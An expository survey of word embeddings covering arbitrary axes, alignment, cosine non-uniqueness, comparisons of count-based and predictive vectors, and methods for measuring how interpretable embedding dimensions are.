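Arbitrary axes make it difficult to compare vectors from separate training runs. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, built vectors from texts of different periods to measure how words had changed in meaning. Their PPMI vectors could be compared directly across periods because each column stands for the same context word in every period. Their SVD and SGNS vectors, however, could be rotated differently in each period. These rotations did not affect cosines within a period, but they made it meaningless to compare a word with its own earlier vector.

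The three words above show why. Suppose their original vectors come from one decade and the turned ones from the next. *Horse*, *dog* and *car* would all seem to have changed, because each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its earlier vector, although the relations between them are the same.

The usual remedy is to find the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible. With the word vectors of period t as the columns of W⁽ᵗ⁾, the best rotation is

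R = argmin ‖ Q · W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and a single SVD solves it. In the example, the solution undoes the 45° rotation, and all three words match exactly. With real text, the words never match exactly, and the distance remaining between a word's two vectors is used to measure how much the word has changed.

That distance also includes any error in the alignment. If many words have changed, the best overall rotation may leave unchanged words slightly out of place. *Time-Out* (2019) proposes avoiding alignment by training once on all periods together, giving a target word a separate label in each period and leaving the context words unlabeled. All versions of the target word then share one set of axes. Alignment is still used, though. *Dynamics of Meaning* aligns its vectors for different centuries using 210 anchor words.

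PPMI vectors avoid the alignment problem, but comparing them can still be misleading because a column keeps the same label even if its context word has changed meaning.

### Similarities can change too

A rotation doesn't change the cosines, but A can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches an axis. If we multiply the first number of every word vector by 3 and divide the first number of every context vector by 3, all the products w·c stay the same. *Dog* is now (6, 0), *horse* is (6, 1) and *car* is still (0, 2). The cosine of *dog* and *horse* rises from 0.89 to 0.99, and that of *car* and *horse* falls from 0.45 to 0.16.

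Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this freedom in recommender systems, where the vectors stand for users and for items such as films. They studied simple linear models that multiply two learned matrices and whose exact solutions they could calculate. Training adds a penalty to discourage large numbers. If this penalty applies to the product of the two matrices, stretching an axis doesn't increase it, so the cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero without changing the model's predictions.

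If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, stretching changes the penalty, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are also the best ones. They illustrate the problem of non-unique cosines with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. With 50 dimensions, three reasonable ways of stretching the same solution gave very different similarities between items.

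Standard SGNS has neither penalty, so its objective alone does not determine the cosines. Training narrows the range of possible cosines, because both sets of vectors start near zero and a small training step changes WᵀW and CᵀC by almost exactly the same amount. An axis therefore can't become long for the words and stay short for the contexts. Rotations are still possible, because they turn both sets in the same way. This limit on axis lengths probably helps explain why cosines between word2vec vectors agree with human ratings as well as they do, and it suggests that the results for recommender systems only partly apply to word2vec.

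Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If all vectors must have length 1, an arbitrary stretch is impossible because it would change the lengths. This argument works when the constraint applies during training. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help if the objective allowed the stretch, because the cosine already divides by the lengths. In the example, *dog* and *horse* would still have a cosine of 0.99.

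As another remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest multiplying the two learned matrices back together and comparing the results in the original space. For word vectors, this means comparing the rows of W·Cᵀ. The choice of A does not affect these rows, and each column again corresponds to a named context word. Anyone who has kept the context vectors can therefore recover named dimensions from a trained model, but each word's vector then has tens of thousands of entries, hardly any of them zero.

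### Why fixing the axes is not enough

Arbitrary axes are only part of the problem, so a sensible rule for choosing them may not solve it. SVD has such a rule. Its first axis captures as much of the table as a single axis can, and each later axis captures as much as possible of what is left while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. This determines the axes completely, except for their signs and ties between equally strong axes.

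The dimensions are still hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues give the example of *pear* in one of their SVD models. Its nearest neighbours are *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*, so the vector places the word among the fruits. But the dimension where *pear* has its largest weight has words unrelated to pears at both ends. The top words are *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search*, and those at the negative end are *sound*, *need*, *s*, *species* and *award*.

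The three-word example shows how a well-defined rule can miss the readable axes. Applied to *dog*, *car* and *horse*, SVD gives these values:

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| car | 0.89 | −1.79 |
| horse | 2.24 | 0 |

The squared lengths of the three vectors add up to 13. The original animal axis accounts for 8 of this and the vehicle axis for 5. SVD finds an axis that accounts for 9. It points in the direction of *horse*, between the animal and vehicle axes, and all three words have positive values on it. The rule favours axes that summarise many words at once, and a mixture of meanings often does that better than a single clear meaning.

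Dimensions are also unreadable because there are too few of them. Murphy and colleagues point out that many properties matter only for certain kinds of things, as wheels do for vehicles, antennae for insects and stripes for some animals. The 35,560 words in their models involve far more such properties than 300 dimensions can keep separate. In their SVD vectors, every dimension is active for every word.

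Rotating the axes can't give every topic its own axis when there are more unrelated topics than dimensions. Suppose there are three unrelated topics and only two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts the topics 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). However the axes are turned, at most one topic lies on an axis, and the other two are mixtures of both dimensions. With enough dimensions, a well-chosen rotation could give each topic its own axis, and some researchers do rotate embeddings to make them more readable.

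Negative values add a third difficulty. Levy and Goldberg note that people easily think of positive associations, such as *Canada* and *snow*, but find it much harder to think of negative ones, such as *Canada* and *desert*. A dimension with negative values also has two ends to interpret. For the top dimension of *pear*, the word lists for the two ends don't look like opposites.

Negative values also obscure why two words are similar. On the original axes, *dog* and *car* have a dot product of zero because they have nothing in common. After the 45° rotation, their products on the two axes are −2 and +2, which still add up to zero. Someone reading each dimension separately would conclude that the words are strongly opposed in one respect and strongly alike in another.

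The SVD vectors in the *pear* example come from counts rather than prediction, yet they have all the disadvantages of a dense vector except arbitrary axes. The loss of interpretability therefore comes from compressing a large table into a few dimensions without constraining what each dimension may contain. Murphy and colleagues' own method also compresses the table, but it requires most values to be zero and none to be negative, and many of its dimensions are readable.

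### What word2vec learns, and in what order

Even if the axes are arbitrary, the directions in which the vectors vary are not. Karkada and colleagues worked out these directions for a close relative of SGNS. They used one vector per word for both roles, replaced the training objective with a simpler formula that is accurate when the dot products are small, and weighted the word pairs so that each had equal influence. With these changes, training amounts to approximating the table

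M(w,c) = ( P(w,c) − P(w) · P(c) ) / ½( P(w,c) + P(w) · P(c) )

where P(w,c) is the probability of the pair and P(w) · P(c) is what chance would predict. The entries measure how far a pair departs from chance, as PMI does, but they always lie between −2 and 2. The pair that occurred 20 times instead of 0.5 has a value of 1.90. A pair that never occurs has −2 instead of minus infinity, so such pairs no longer dominate the errors.

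The best d-dimensional solution consists of the d strongest directions of this table, in any rotation. Karkada and colleagues write that the space has "no privileged coordinate basis". Starting from very small random vectors, training picks up the directions one after another. The k-th direction appears after a time of about

τ_k = (1/λ_k) · ln( λ_k / s_k² )

where λ_k is the strength of the direction and s_k² its tiny starting value. A direction that is twice as strong takes about half as long.

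To see whether real word2vec behaves in the same way, they trained both versions on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The simplified version answered 65.1% of the Google analogy questions correctly and word2vec 68.0%, compared with 50.6% for SVD on a PPMI table. The directions also matched closely. These are the words closest to some of them in the word2vec vectors:

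| Direction | Closest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson |
| 2 | government, council, national, established |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed, naval |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, laid |

The first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. Direction 11 is clearly about war, but by direction 100 no theme is recognisable. SVD on the PPMI table gave similar results, with people's names at the start and no recognisable theme at direction 100.

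This qualifies the *pear* example. Some dimensions are readable when the axes follow the strongest directions, but these are mostly the early ones, and they describe broad subjects. The difference between a pear and a plum probably lies in the many weaker directions, which have no clear theme. A person also has to calculate the directions after training, because the columns in a word2vec file are an unknown rotation of them.

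Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe or train at the largest scales. In real word2vec, the directions mix slightly during training.

### What a person can still interpret

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so anything that depends only on these keeps its meaning. The nearest neighbours of *pear*, for example, are fruits whichever way the axes point. A person can therefore interpret a dense vector by looking at the words whose vectors are closest to it, without knowing what any single dimension means.

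Differences between words are stable in the same sense. In the small example, *dog* minus *car* is (2, −2) on the original axes and (2.83, 0) after the turn. Both describe the direction from vehicles to animals, and adding the difference to another word has the same effect in both versions, which is why analogies work. Such a difference rarely matches a single strong direction of the whole embedding. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between two forms of a verb, as in *went* and *going*, is spread over a handful of these strong directions, many of which concern history or change over time.

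Rotation also preserves clusters, and Freyaldenhoven gives conditions under which they have a definite meaning. Suppose every document is a mixture of K topics, and each topic has its own word probabilities. If an embedding reproduces the co-occurrence ratios exactly, the distance between two words depends only on each word's relative probabilities across the topics. Two words with the same relative probabilities get identical vectors, even if one is much rarer. *Vet* and *veterinarian*, which are separate columns in a count table, would then have the same vector if they differed only in frequency. All exact solutions give the same distances because they differ only by a rotation. SGNS uses the logarithms of the ratios, and Freyaldenhoven proves that it recovers the same arrangement with some distortion.

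The average of a document's word vectors then reflects its mixture of topics, so documents whose averages cluster together are about similar things. Real documents are not random draws from a few topics, so the proof is only a guide to what happens in practice. As a test, Freyaldenhoven had a language model write 500-word economic descriptions of 363 metropolitan areas in the United States, turned the descriptions into vectors and grouped them by distance. The groups were recognisable types of local economy, such as fast-growing cities in the Sunbelt and areas that depend on energy and resource extraction. They also differed more sharply in their patterns of local employment than groups based on a chosen set of industry and population figures.

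## Do dense vectors perform better than count-based ones?

Dense vectors have no readable dimensions, so the main reason to accept them would be better performance. Two large comparisons, published a year apart, had conflicting results. Baroni and colleagues found that predictive embeddings beat count-based vectors on almost every test. Levy and colleagues gave both kinds of vector the same settings and found that neither kind consistently performed better.

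### A clear win for prediction

Baroni and colleagues had worked with count-based vectors for years, and they admit they had hoped the enthusiasm for word2vec was all hype. They built 36 count-based and 48 predictive models from the same 2.8 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. They kept all 300,000 context words as dimensions in some count-based models and compressed the others with either SVD or non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers.

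The predictive models all used CBOW (continuous bag of words), the other training method in word2vec. CBOW adds up the vectors of the surrounding words in the window and predicts the middle word from the sum.

Besides ratings and analogies, the tests included 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, an English exam. One question asks which of *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated* means the same as *levied*. Another test was to sort 402 concepts into 21 categories. Two more measured selectional preference, which is how well a noun suits a verb as its subject or object. *People*, for example, is a typical subject of *eat* and a very untypical object. These are the best scores of each kind of model, as percentages or as correlations multiplied by 100:

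| Test | Count-based | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 (ratings) | 62 | 75 |
| MEN (ratings) | 72 | 80 |
| TOEFL (synonyms) | 76 | 91 |
| Sorting into categories | 66 | 75 |
| Selectional preference, 211 pairs | 41 | 41 |
| Selectional preference, 100 pairs | 27 | 28 |
| Google analogies | 49 | 68 |

The predictive models also depended less on their settings. The worst of them scored 60 on WordSim353, almost as high as the best count-based model, while the worst count-based model scored 16. Learning alone doesn't guarantee good vectors, though. An older set of learned embeddings by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, which took two months to train on Wikipedia, scored 48 on WordSim353 and 11 on the analogies. Baroni and colleagues point out that they would have concluded that counting was better if they had used only those embeddings.

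The ranking within the count-based group is more relevant to interpretability. The best count-based model was the uncompressed one, with 300,000 explicit dimensions and PMI weights. Its average rank across the tests was 35, compared with 42 for the best SVD model and 52 for the best non-negative factorisation, so compressing the counts lowered accuracy as well as removing the dimensions' names. The best predictive model, with 400 dimensions, had an average rank of 10.

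Baroni and colleagues ended by asking whether the dimensions of predictive models could be read as broad areas of meaning, the way the developers of latent semantic analysis had described its dimensions. Later work by Karkada and colleagues suggests that the strongest directions can be read this way, but that they don't coincide with the columns of the vectors.

### The same settings for both

Levy and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair. SGNS approximates a table of PMI values, so it uses nearly the same information as a count-based model. But word2vec also includes several small adjustments to the data that its designers had already tuned, and many of these work just as well on a table of counts.

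To test this, they trained 672 sets of vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia: 72 with PPMI, 432 with SVD, 144 with SGNS and 24 with GloVe. The dense vectors had 500 dimensions. Three of the adjustments matter most for the count-based models.

Context smoothing raises context counts to the power of 0.75, which lowers the PMI of rare contexts. It raised the best PPMI score on the MSR analogies from 44.3% to 53.5% and didn't lower the PPMI score on any test. Levy and colleagues recommend always using it.

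Shifted PMI comes from the log k in the SGNS objective, where k is the number of random words per true pair. The same shift can be applied to a PPMI table:

SPPMI(w,c) = max( PMI(w,c) − log k, 0 )

With k = 5, a cell is zero unless the word and the context occur together more than five times as often as chance predicts, which leaves fewer nonzero entries for a person to read. This setting raised PPMI's score by 4.9 points on ratings of relatedness but lowered it by 9.2 points on the MSR analogies, and with SVD it lowered every score.

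Eigenvalue weighting affects only SVD. Instead of the usual vectors, U_d · Σ_d, one can use

W = U_d · Σ_d^p

with p = 1 for the usual version, p = 0.5 to reduce the influence of the strengths in Σ_d, or p = 0 to ignore them. In the example with *dog*, *car* and *horse*, the two SVD axes have strengths 3 and 2. Setting p to 0 divides the values on the first axis by 3 and those on the second by 2, and the cosine of *dog* and *horse* falls from 0.89 to 0.80, because the axis they share no longer counts for so much.

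The usual version (p = 1) performs worse than either alternative, even though it reproduces the similarities of the full table as closely as d dimensions allow. With a window of two words on each side, its average score on the similarity tests was 0.551, compared with about 0.61 for either alternative. Levy and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

They then chose the best settings for each method by cross-validation, which means tuning on one half of a test set, scoring on the other half, and then swapping the halves. These are the results for the two-word window, with the multiplicative rule for analogies unless the table states otherwise:

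| Test | PPMI | SVD | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353, similarity | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| WordSim353, relatedness | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.605 |
| MEN | 0.744 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Rare Words | 0.457 | 0.508 | 0.449 | 0.389 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.382 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.388 |
| Google analogies | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.689 | 0.666 |
| Google analogies, additive rule | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.676 | 0.649 |
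| MSR analogies | 0.535 | 0.468 | 0.644 | 0.591 |

On the six sets of ratings they used (the five in the table and one more), PPMI averages 0.611, SVD 0.633, SGNS 0.630 and GloVe 0.573. PPMI, whose dimensions have names, therefore scores about 0.02 lower than SVD and SGNS but higher than GloVe, one of the two famous methods without named dimensions.

"No consistent advantage" is a slightly generous summary for PPMI, because SGNS beats it on six of the eight test sets, though mostly by narrow margins. The exception is the grammatical MSR set, where SGNS leads by 11 points. Levy and colleagues suggest that grammatical relations depend on contexts such as determiners and other function words, and that SGNS may make better use of these. Consistent with this, PPMI's score on the same set fell by 12 points when they randomly removed very frequent words from the text. In Levy and Goldberg's earlier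 analogy study, explicit vectors nearly matched learned ones on MSR, probably because having separate dimensions for each context position helped with grammar.

### Why the two studies disagree

Levy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unequal settings. Baroni and colleagues ran word2vec with its recommended settings, including smoothing and several random words per true pair, but ran the count-based models without smoothing or a shift, and used SVD with p = 1.

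The choice of p can't explain the whole gap, because the best count-based model in the earlier study didn't use SVD at all. But the later figures allow a rough check of the rest. Suppose we take PPMI with all the adjustments switched off and CBOW with word2vec's recommended settings, which is close to the original match. CBOW then leads by these margins, in points:

| Test | Unequal settings, later study | Original study |
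|---|---|---|
| MEN | 7 | 8 |
| WordSim353, similarity | 6 | 10 |
| WordSim353, relatedness | 7 | 11 |
| Google analogies, additive rule | 6 | 19 |

Unequal settings thus reproduce most of the gap on MEN and over half of it on WordSim353, but less than a third of the gap on analogies. The rest could come from the larger collection of text, or from picking the best of 48 models on each test. The original study also used the additive rule for analogies. Under that rule, PPMI trails SGNS by 12 points even after tuning, but under the multiplicative rule it trails by only one point.

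Levy and colleagues' explanation therefore holds up well for word similarity but only partly for analogies. Their most direct evidence is that PPMI and SGNS scored almost the same on MEN (0.688 and 0.686) with the adjustments switched off for both.

### Small collections and rare words

Both studies used billions of words. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained the same methods on 1 million to 1 billion words of British web pages. They used two sets of synonym questions and three sets of ratings, and kept the settings as similar as possible instead of tuning each method. They also included an unusual form of SVD that throws away the 200 strongest dimensions and keeps the next 2,800. Averaging their five scores for each method gives:

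| Words of text | PPMI | SVD, strongest 200 | SVD, next 2,800 | SGNS | CBOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14.3 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 million | 32.2 | 25.6 | 34.7 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| 100 million | 43.2 | 32.2 | 49.8 | 45.7 | 41.5 |
| 1 billion | 47.6 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

With 1 million words, no method is usable, since guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. With 10 million, PPMI scores higher than both word2vec methods. SGNS overtakes PPMI between 10 and 100 million words and leads it by more than seven points at a billion.

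That lead is much larger than in the tuned comparison. On MEN it is 14 points, while Levy and colleagues found three. The text and some of the settings differ, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but an explicit model used without tuning does seem to lose well over two points. Smoothing alone would not have closed the gap, since Sahlgren and Lenci tried it and saw no consistent improvement.

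The unusual SVD is the most reliable method in the table. As with eigenvalue weighting, the result shows that SVD works better when its strongest dimensions have less influence. This is a problem for interpretability, because the strongest dimensions are the most likely to have a recognisable theme.

Sahlgren and Lenci also sorted the test words by frequency. For the most frequent third of the vocabulary, SGNS scored 68.8 and PPMI 55.5. For the rarest third, words that occur at most 728 times in a billion, CBOW scored 27.1, PPMI 25.8, SGNS 18.8 and the unusual SVD 10.9, the lowest. Only 350 test items fall into the rare group and the scores vary a lot between tests, so the small difference between CBOW and PPMI means little. But there is no sign that choosing readable vectors for rare words lowers accuracy.

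### Better contexts for explicit vectors

The comparisons so far use nearby words as contexts. Gamallo's *Comparing Explicit and Predictive Distributional Semantic Models Endowed with Syntactic Contexts* uses grammatical relations instead. A parser works out the structure of each sentence. From "Mary smiled", the program then records "has Mary as its subject" as a context of *smiled*, and "is the subject of smile" as a context of *Mary*. A reader learns more from such a dimension than from a bare context word, because it includes the relation.

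Gamallo also shortens the vectors by keeping only the contexts with the highest log-likelihood ratio for each word. This ratio measures how strongly a word and a context are associated, and rare events distort it less than they distort PMI. The limit per word is the square root of the number of different contexts, or 659 for the roughly 435,000 syntactic contexts.

Gamallo compared these vectors with 300-dimensional SGNS embeddings, using a parsed copy of Wikipedia for both, and repeated the comparison with ordinary windows of five words on each side:

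| Test | Syntactic, counts | Syntactic, SGNS | Window, counts | Window, SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353, similarity | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| WordSim353, relatedness | 0.540 | 0.492 | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Synonym questions | 75.5% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Capital cities (additive rule) | 23.4% | 35.3% | 93.5% | 94.9% |

The filtered syntactic counts do best of the four on a set of more than 23,000 synonym questions. Their lead comes from nouns and verbs, while window-based SGNS is better on adjectives.

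On the analogies about capitals, count-based and dense vectors both do well with window-based contexts and both fail badly with syntactic ones, so the difference comes from the contexts rather than the counting. *Paris* and *France* often occur near each other and near the same words, but they play different grammatical roles. Their cosine is 0.59 with window-based counts and 0.07 with syntactic ones. Choosing syntactic dimensions for their clarity therefore also means accepting a narrower kind of similarity.

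Gamallo also tested the vectors against two thesauruses, and the syntactic counts again did best. These figures call for caution, because the syntactic embeddings' scores for nouns and verbs are identical across three different lists of correct answers, which is hardly possible. The comparison with window-based SGNS is more reliable. When the program named the single most similar noun, the syntactic counts scored 0.105 and window-based SGNS scored 0.081.

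The two approaches also suggest different kinds of words. For *insane*, the syntactic counts give *mad*, *psychotic*, *evil*, *paranoid* and *cruel*. The syntactic embeddings give *senile*, *impotent*, *catatonic*, *repentant* and *jobless*, and rank *mad* 39th. Gamallo thinks that embeddings favour low-frequency words because they can learn something from few examples, while counts favour words with plenty of evidence. Gamallo acknowledges that the settings may also contribute to the difference.

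### What explicit dimensions cost

The accuracy advantage of dense vectors over count-based ones depends mostly on the task and on how much effort goes into tuning the settings. With careful tuning, the gap is about two points on word similarity and about eleven on grammatical analogies. Without tuning, it can exceed ten points on some similarity tests. Dense vectors may have no advantage on small text collections, or on synonyms when the vectors use syntactic contexts.

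Memory is a more serious problem on large collections. Levy and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10.5 billion words and a vocabulary of about 620,000. SGNS took roughly half a day for each choice of settings, and GloVe took several days. The count-based methods used so much memory that Levy and colleagues left them out. This limit affects accuracy, because SGNS improved on the larger collection, reaching 75.8% on the Google analogies and 72.9% on MSR. On three of the six sets of ratings, though, the extra text helped less than trying more settings on the smaller collection.

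An explicit vector gains entries as the program reads more text, because new pairs of words keep turning up, while a dense vector stays the same length. Levy and Goldberg's explicit vectors average 1,595 non-zero entries each, or about 300 million in total, and each entry has to be stored with a column number. The 600-dimensional SGNS vectors for the same words need about 114 million numbers and no column numbers, so they take up roughly a fifth of the space.

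Filtering considerably reduces the memory that count-based vectors need. Gamallo stores the vectors in a hash table, which looks up each word-context pair directly and takes no space for zeros. With at most 659 entries per word, the table is no more than a few times the size of a 300-dimensional embedding. Counting also gives the same vectors every time, because it has no random starting point. *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings* (2026) gives light computation and reproducibility, rather than maximal accuracy, as the reasons for using sparse PPMI methods.

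Explicit vectors are weakest as input to other programs, such as one that labels parts of speech or decides whether a film review is positive. In tests of 44 sets of static vectors on 33 data sets, PPMI vectors with 10,000 explicit dimensions did about as well overall as SVD vectors and nearly as well as GloVe, while SGNS and fastText ranked highest. In tests of synonyms and of sorting words into categories, only about 6% of the differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant, leaving aside a few methods that did badly everywhere. On eight tasks that used the vectors as input to another program, the figure was 40%, and the predictive embeddings were clearly ahead.

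The same tests on isolated words included newer dense vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model, averaged over up to ten sentences per word. These did not widen the gap between dense and count-based vectors, because the best static vectors scored higher on most of the data sets.

Much of the difficulty of using count-based vectors as input probably comes from their size. Suppose a simple program labels a word's part of speech from the vectors of that word and its two neighbours on each side. With 300 dimensions it has 1,500 input numbers, and with 10,000 dimensions it has 50,000. It must learn a separate weight for each pairing of an input number with a possible label, usually from a limited number of labelled examples.

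Many of those inputs also duplicate each other. Çöltekin (2026), in lecture slides for a University of Tübingen course, lists better generalisation among the advantages of dense vectors, because compression removes redundancy. If the context words *vet* and *veterinarian* are separate dimensions, the program can't apply what it learns about one to the other. In a dense vector, both context words mostly affect the same numbers, so the program can apply what it learned from one to words that occur only with the other.

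## How is the interpretability of a dimension measured?

The word intrusion test is the closest equivalent for interpretability to the standard tests of accuracy, such as similarity ratings and analogies. People see the top words of a dimension mixed with one word that doesn't belong, and they try to pick it out. The more often they succeed, the more interpretable the dimension. Running the test with people is slow and expensive, so researchers have also developed automatic substitutes.

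### The word intrusion test

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models. A topic model extracts themes, or topics, from a collection of documents and gives every word a probability in each one. Researchers had usually judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and had assumed that people could make sense of the topics.

A topic resembles a dimension of a word vector, since every word has a value on it and people read it by its highest-scoring words. Murphy and colleagues could therefore apply the test to word vectors almost unchanged. For each dimension, they sorted the words by value and took the top five. They added an intruder that was in the bottom half of this dimension but in the top 10% of another one. They then shuffled the six words and showed them to people. One of their items was

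{bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet}

where *quickly* is the intruder and the others are parts of a house.

The intruder needs a low value on the tested dimension because it might otherwise share the meaning of the top words. It needs a high value on another dimension so that people don't pick it out just because it is rare. If the top words have nothing in common, no word stands out and people have to guess. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with {car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire}.

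They score a topic by its precision, the share of judges who pick the intruder:

precision = judges who pick the intruder / all judges

Guessing gives a precision of 1/6 (about 17%) with six words and 1/5 (20%) with five. The chance level also depends on how the answers are combined. Murphy and colleagues had three judges per item and used the majority answer. If all three guess, the probability that at least two pick the intruder is 3 · (1/6)² · (5/6) + (1/6)³, or about 7%.

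A low score doesn't always mean that a list is meaningless. One topic in the original study had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Four of these words are clearly about politics, but the topic failed the test because seven of the eight judges chose *taxis*, one of the topic's own words, as the word that didn't belong.

An average score can hide differences between dimensions, which is one reason to report how far the judges agree. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) tested both ends of the 512 dimensions of a word2vec model, using 1,024 lists of four top words and an intruder. Three people judged the lists and found the intruder 31% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. That could mean that the judges did slightly better than chance on every list, or that a few lists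 were clear and the rest were meaningless. If every list had the same 31% chance of success, all three judges would have found the intruder in about 30 lists. They did so in 90, so some dimensions are much clearer than others.

In another 120 lists, all three judges agreed on a wrong word, as with *taxis*. Guessing would produce about 33 such lists. The paper's figure is 8, which apparently doesn't account for there being four wrong words to agree on. So even when a word2vec dimension has a recognisable theme, one of its top words often doesn't fit.

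In the original study, Chang and colleagues also found that the correlated topic model was usually the best of three models at predicting unseen documents, but that people found its topics the hardest to interpret. This model allows for topics that tend to occur together. Chang and colleagues note that the comparison may be flawed, because an intruder from one topic may fit quite well into a closely related one.

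### Using distances instead of judges

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced the judges with a calculation called DistRatio. If the top words of a dimension belong together, their vectors should be close to each other and far from the intruder's. For each dimension i, the program calculates two averages:

IntraDist_i = average distance between two of the top five words

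InterDist_i = average distance between a top word and the intruder

The score is the mean ratio over all d dimensions:

DistRatio = (1/d) · Σ InterDist_i / IntraDist_i

A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is no farther from the top words than the top words are from each other. Sun and colleagues used straight-line distance and averaged ten runs because the choice of intruder is partly random. With 300 dimensions, GloVe scored 1.07, CBOW 1.09 and skip-gram 1.12, while three kinds of sparse vector scored between 1.24 and 1.55.

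DistRatio evaluates an embedding using the embedding's own distances, so if unrelated words are close together in it, they count as coherent, regardless of how a person would judge them.

The ratio can also exceed 1 when the top words share no meaning. Suppose all five top words have a value of 3 on the tested dimension, the intruder has 0, and any two of the six words are 4 apart on the remaining dimensions. The top words are then 4 apart from each other and √(4² + 3²) = 5 from the intruder, so the ratio is 1.25. In a dense vector, one dimension out of 300 has little effect on the distances, and random numbers would give a ratio of about 1.02. In a sparse vector, a single dimension can account for much of the distance, so sparse vectors may score higher partly for this reason.

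### Comparing dimensions with lists of categories

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues wanted an automatic interpretability score that still reflects human judgement (*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, 2017). Starting from word lists on an educational website, they built SEMCAT, a set of 6,559 words in 110 categories such as art, cooking and geography, with an average of 91 words per category.

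Let S_j be the words in category j, n_j their number, and V_i(λ · n_j) the λ · n_j words with the highest values on dimension i. The score of the dimension for that category is

score(i,j) = 100 · |S_j ∩ V_i(λ · n_j)| / n_j

A category's score on a dimension is the percentage of its words that are among the words with the highest values on that dimension, or the percentage among those with the lowest values, whichever is larger. The number of words checked at each end is λ times the number of words in the category. Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5, so for a category of 91 words, the program checks the top 455 and the bottom 455 words in a vocabulary of 50,000. A dimension's score is that of its highest-scoring category, and the embedding's score is the average over all dimensions.

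Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions on the English Wikipedia. These scored 12.0, compared with 5.1 for random vectors and 71.3 for vectors whose dimensions they built from the 110 categories. The random score is well above zero because each dimension is scored on its best match among the 110 categories, at either end. They describe GloVe as close to the random baseline, which slightly understates its score, since it is more than twice as high. The score is still low, because for a category of average size it means that only about 11 of the 91 words are among the 455 most extreme.

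GloVe's lead over random vectors also depends on the categories used. With all 110 categories but only the most typical 40% of the words in each, GloVe scored 8.9 and random vectors 6.7. With 30 complete categories, the scores were 8.4 and 4.3.

To see where each category is represented, Şenel and colleagues compared the values of its words on a dimension with those of all other words. With μ_p and σ_p as the mean and standard deviation for the category, and μ_q and σ_q for the other words, they used the Bhattacharyya distance:

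W = ¼ · ln[ ¼ · (σ_p²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σ_p² + 2) ] + ¼ · (μ_p − μ_q)² / (σ_p² + σ_q²)

The distance is zero if the category looks like a random selection of words. It grows if the category's average or spread differs from that of the whole vocabulary. On dimension 57, for example, words for jobs average 0.44, while the whole vocabulary averages −0.05. Their average is almost as high on dimension 221, at 0.38, but it means little because the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there.

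The results for GloVe varied widely:

- The 2nd dimension mainly represents one category, the sciences.
- The 45th represents housing, rooms and the sciences.
- The 6th represents many categories, all of them weakly.
- A few dimensions contain most of the information about mathematics.
- The information about animals and tools is scattered over many dimensions.

The metals category had the strongest total representation across all dimensions, because it is small and its words are close together. The pirate category had the weakest, because its words are far apart. A second training run from a different random start gave similar totals and similar patterns of concentration. So GloVe learns these categories, but most of them don't have a dimension of their own.

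QVEC, which Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, uses 41 broad categories from the lexical database WordNet. Each of 4,199 words has a value in each category, equal to the share of its uses that have this sense in a hand-labelled text:

| | chicken | duck | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| food | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
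| motion | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The program matches each dimension x_i with the category s_j that it correlates with most strongly, and adds up the correlations:

QVEC = Σ_i max_j r(x_i, s_j)

A dimension with no positive correlation adds nothing to the score. The matching also gives each matched dimension a label, though only an approximate one. CBOW with 300 dimensions scores 40.3, an average correlation of just 0.13 per dimension. One skip-gram dimension matches the body category with a correlation of 0.26. Its top ten words include *amputated*, *sprained*, *concussion* and *abdominal*, but also the surname *Semenya*.

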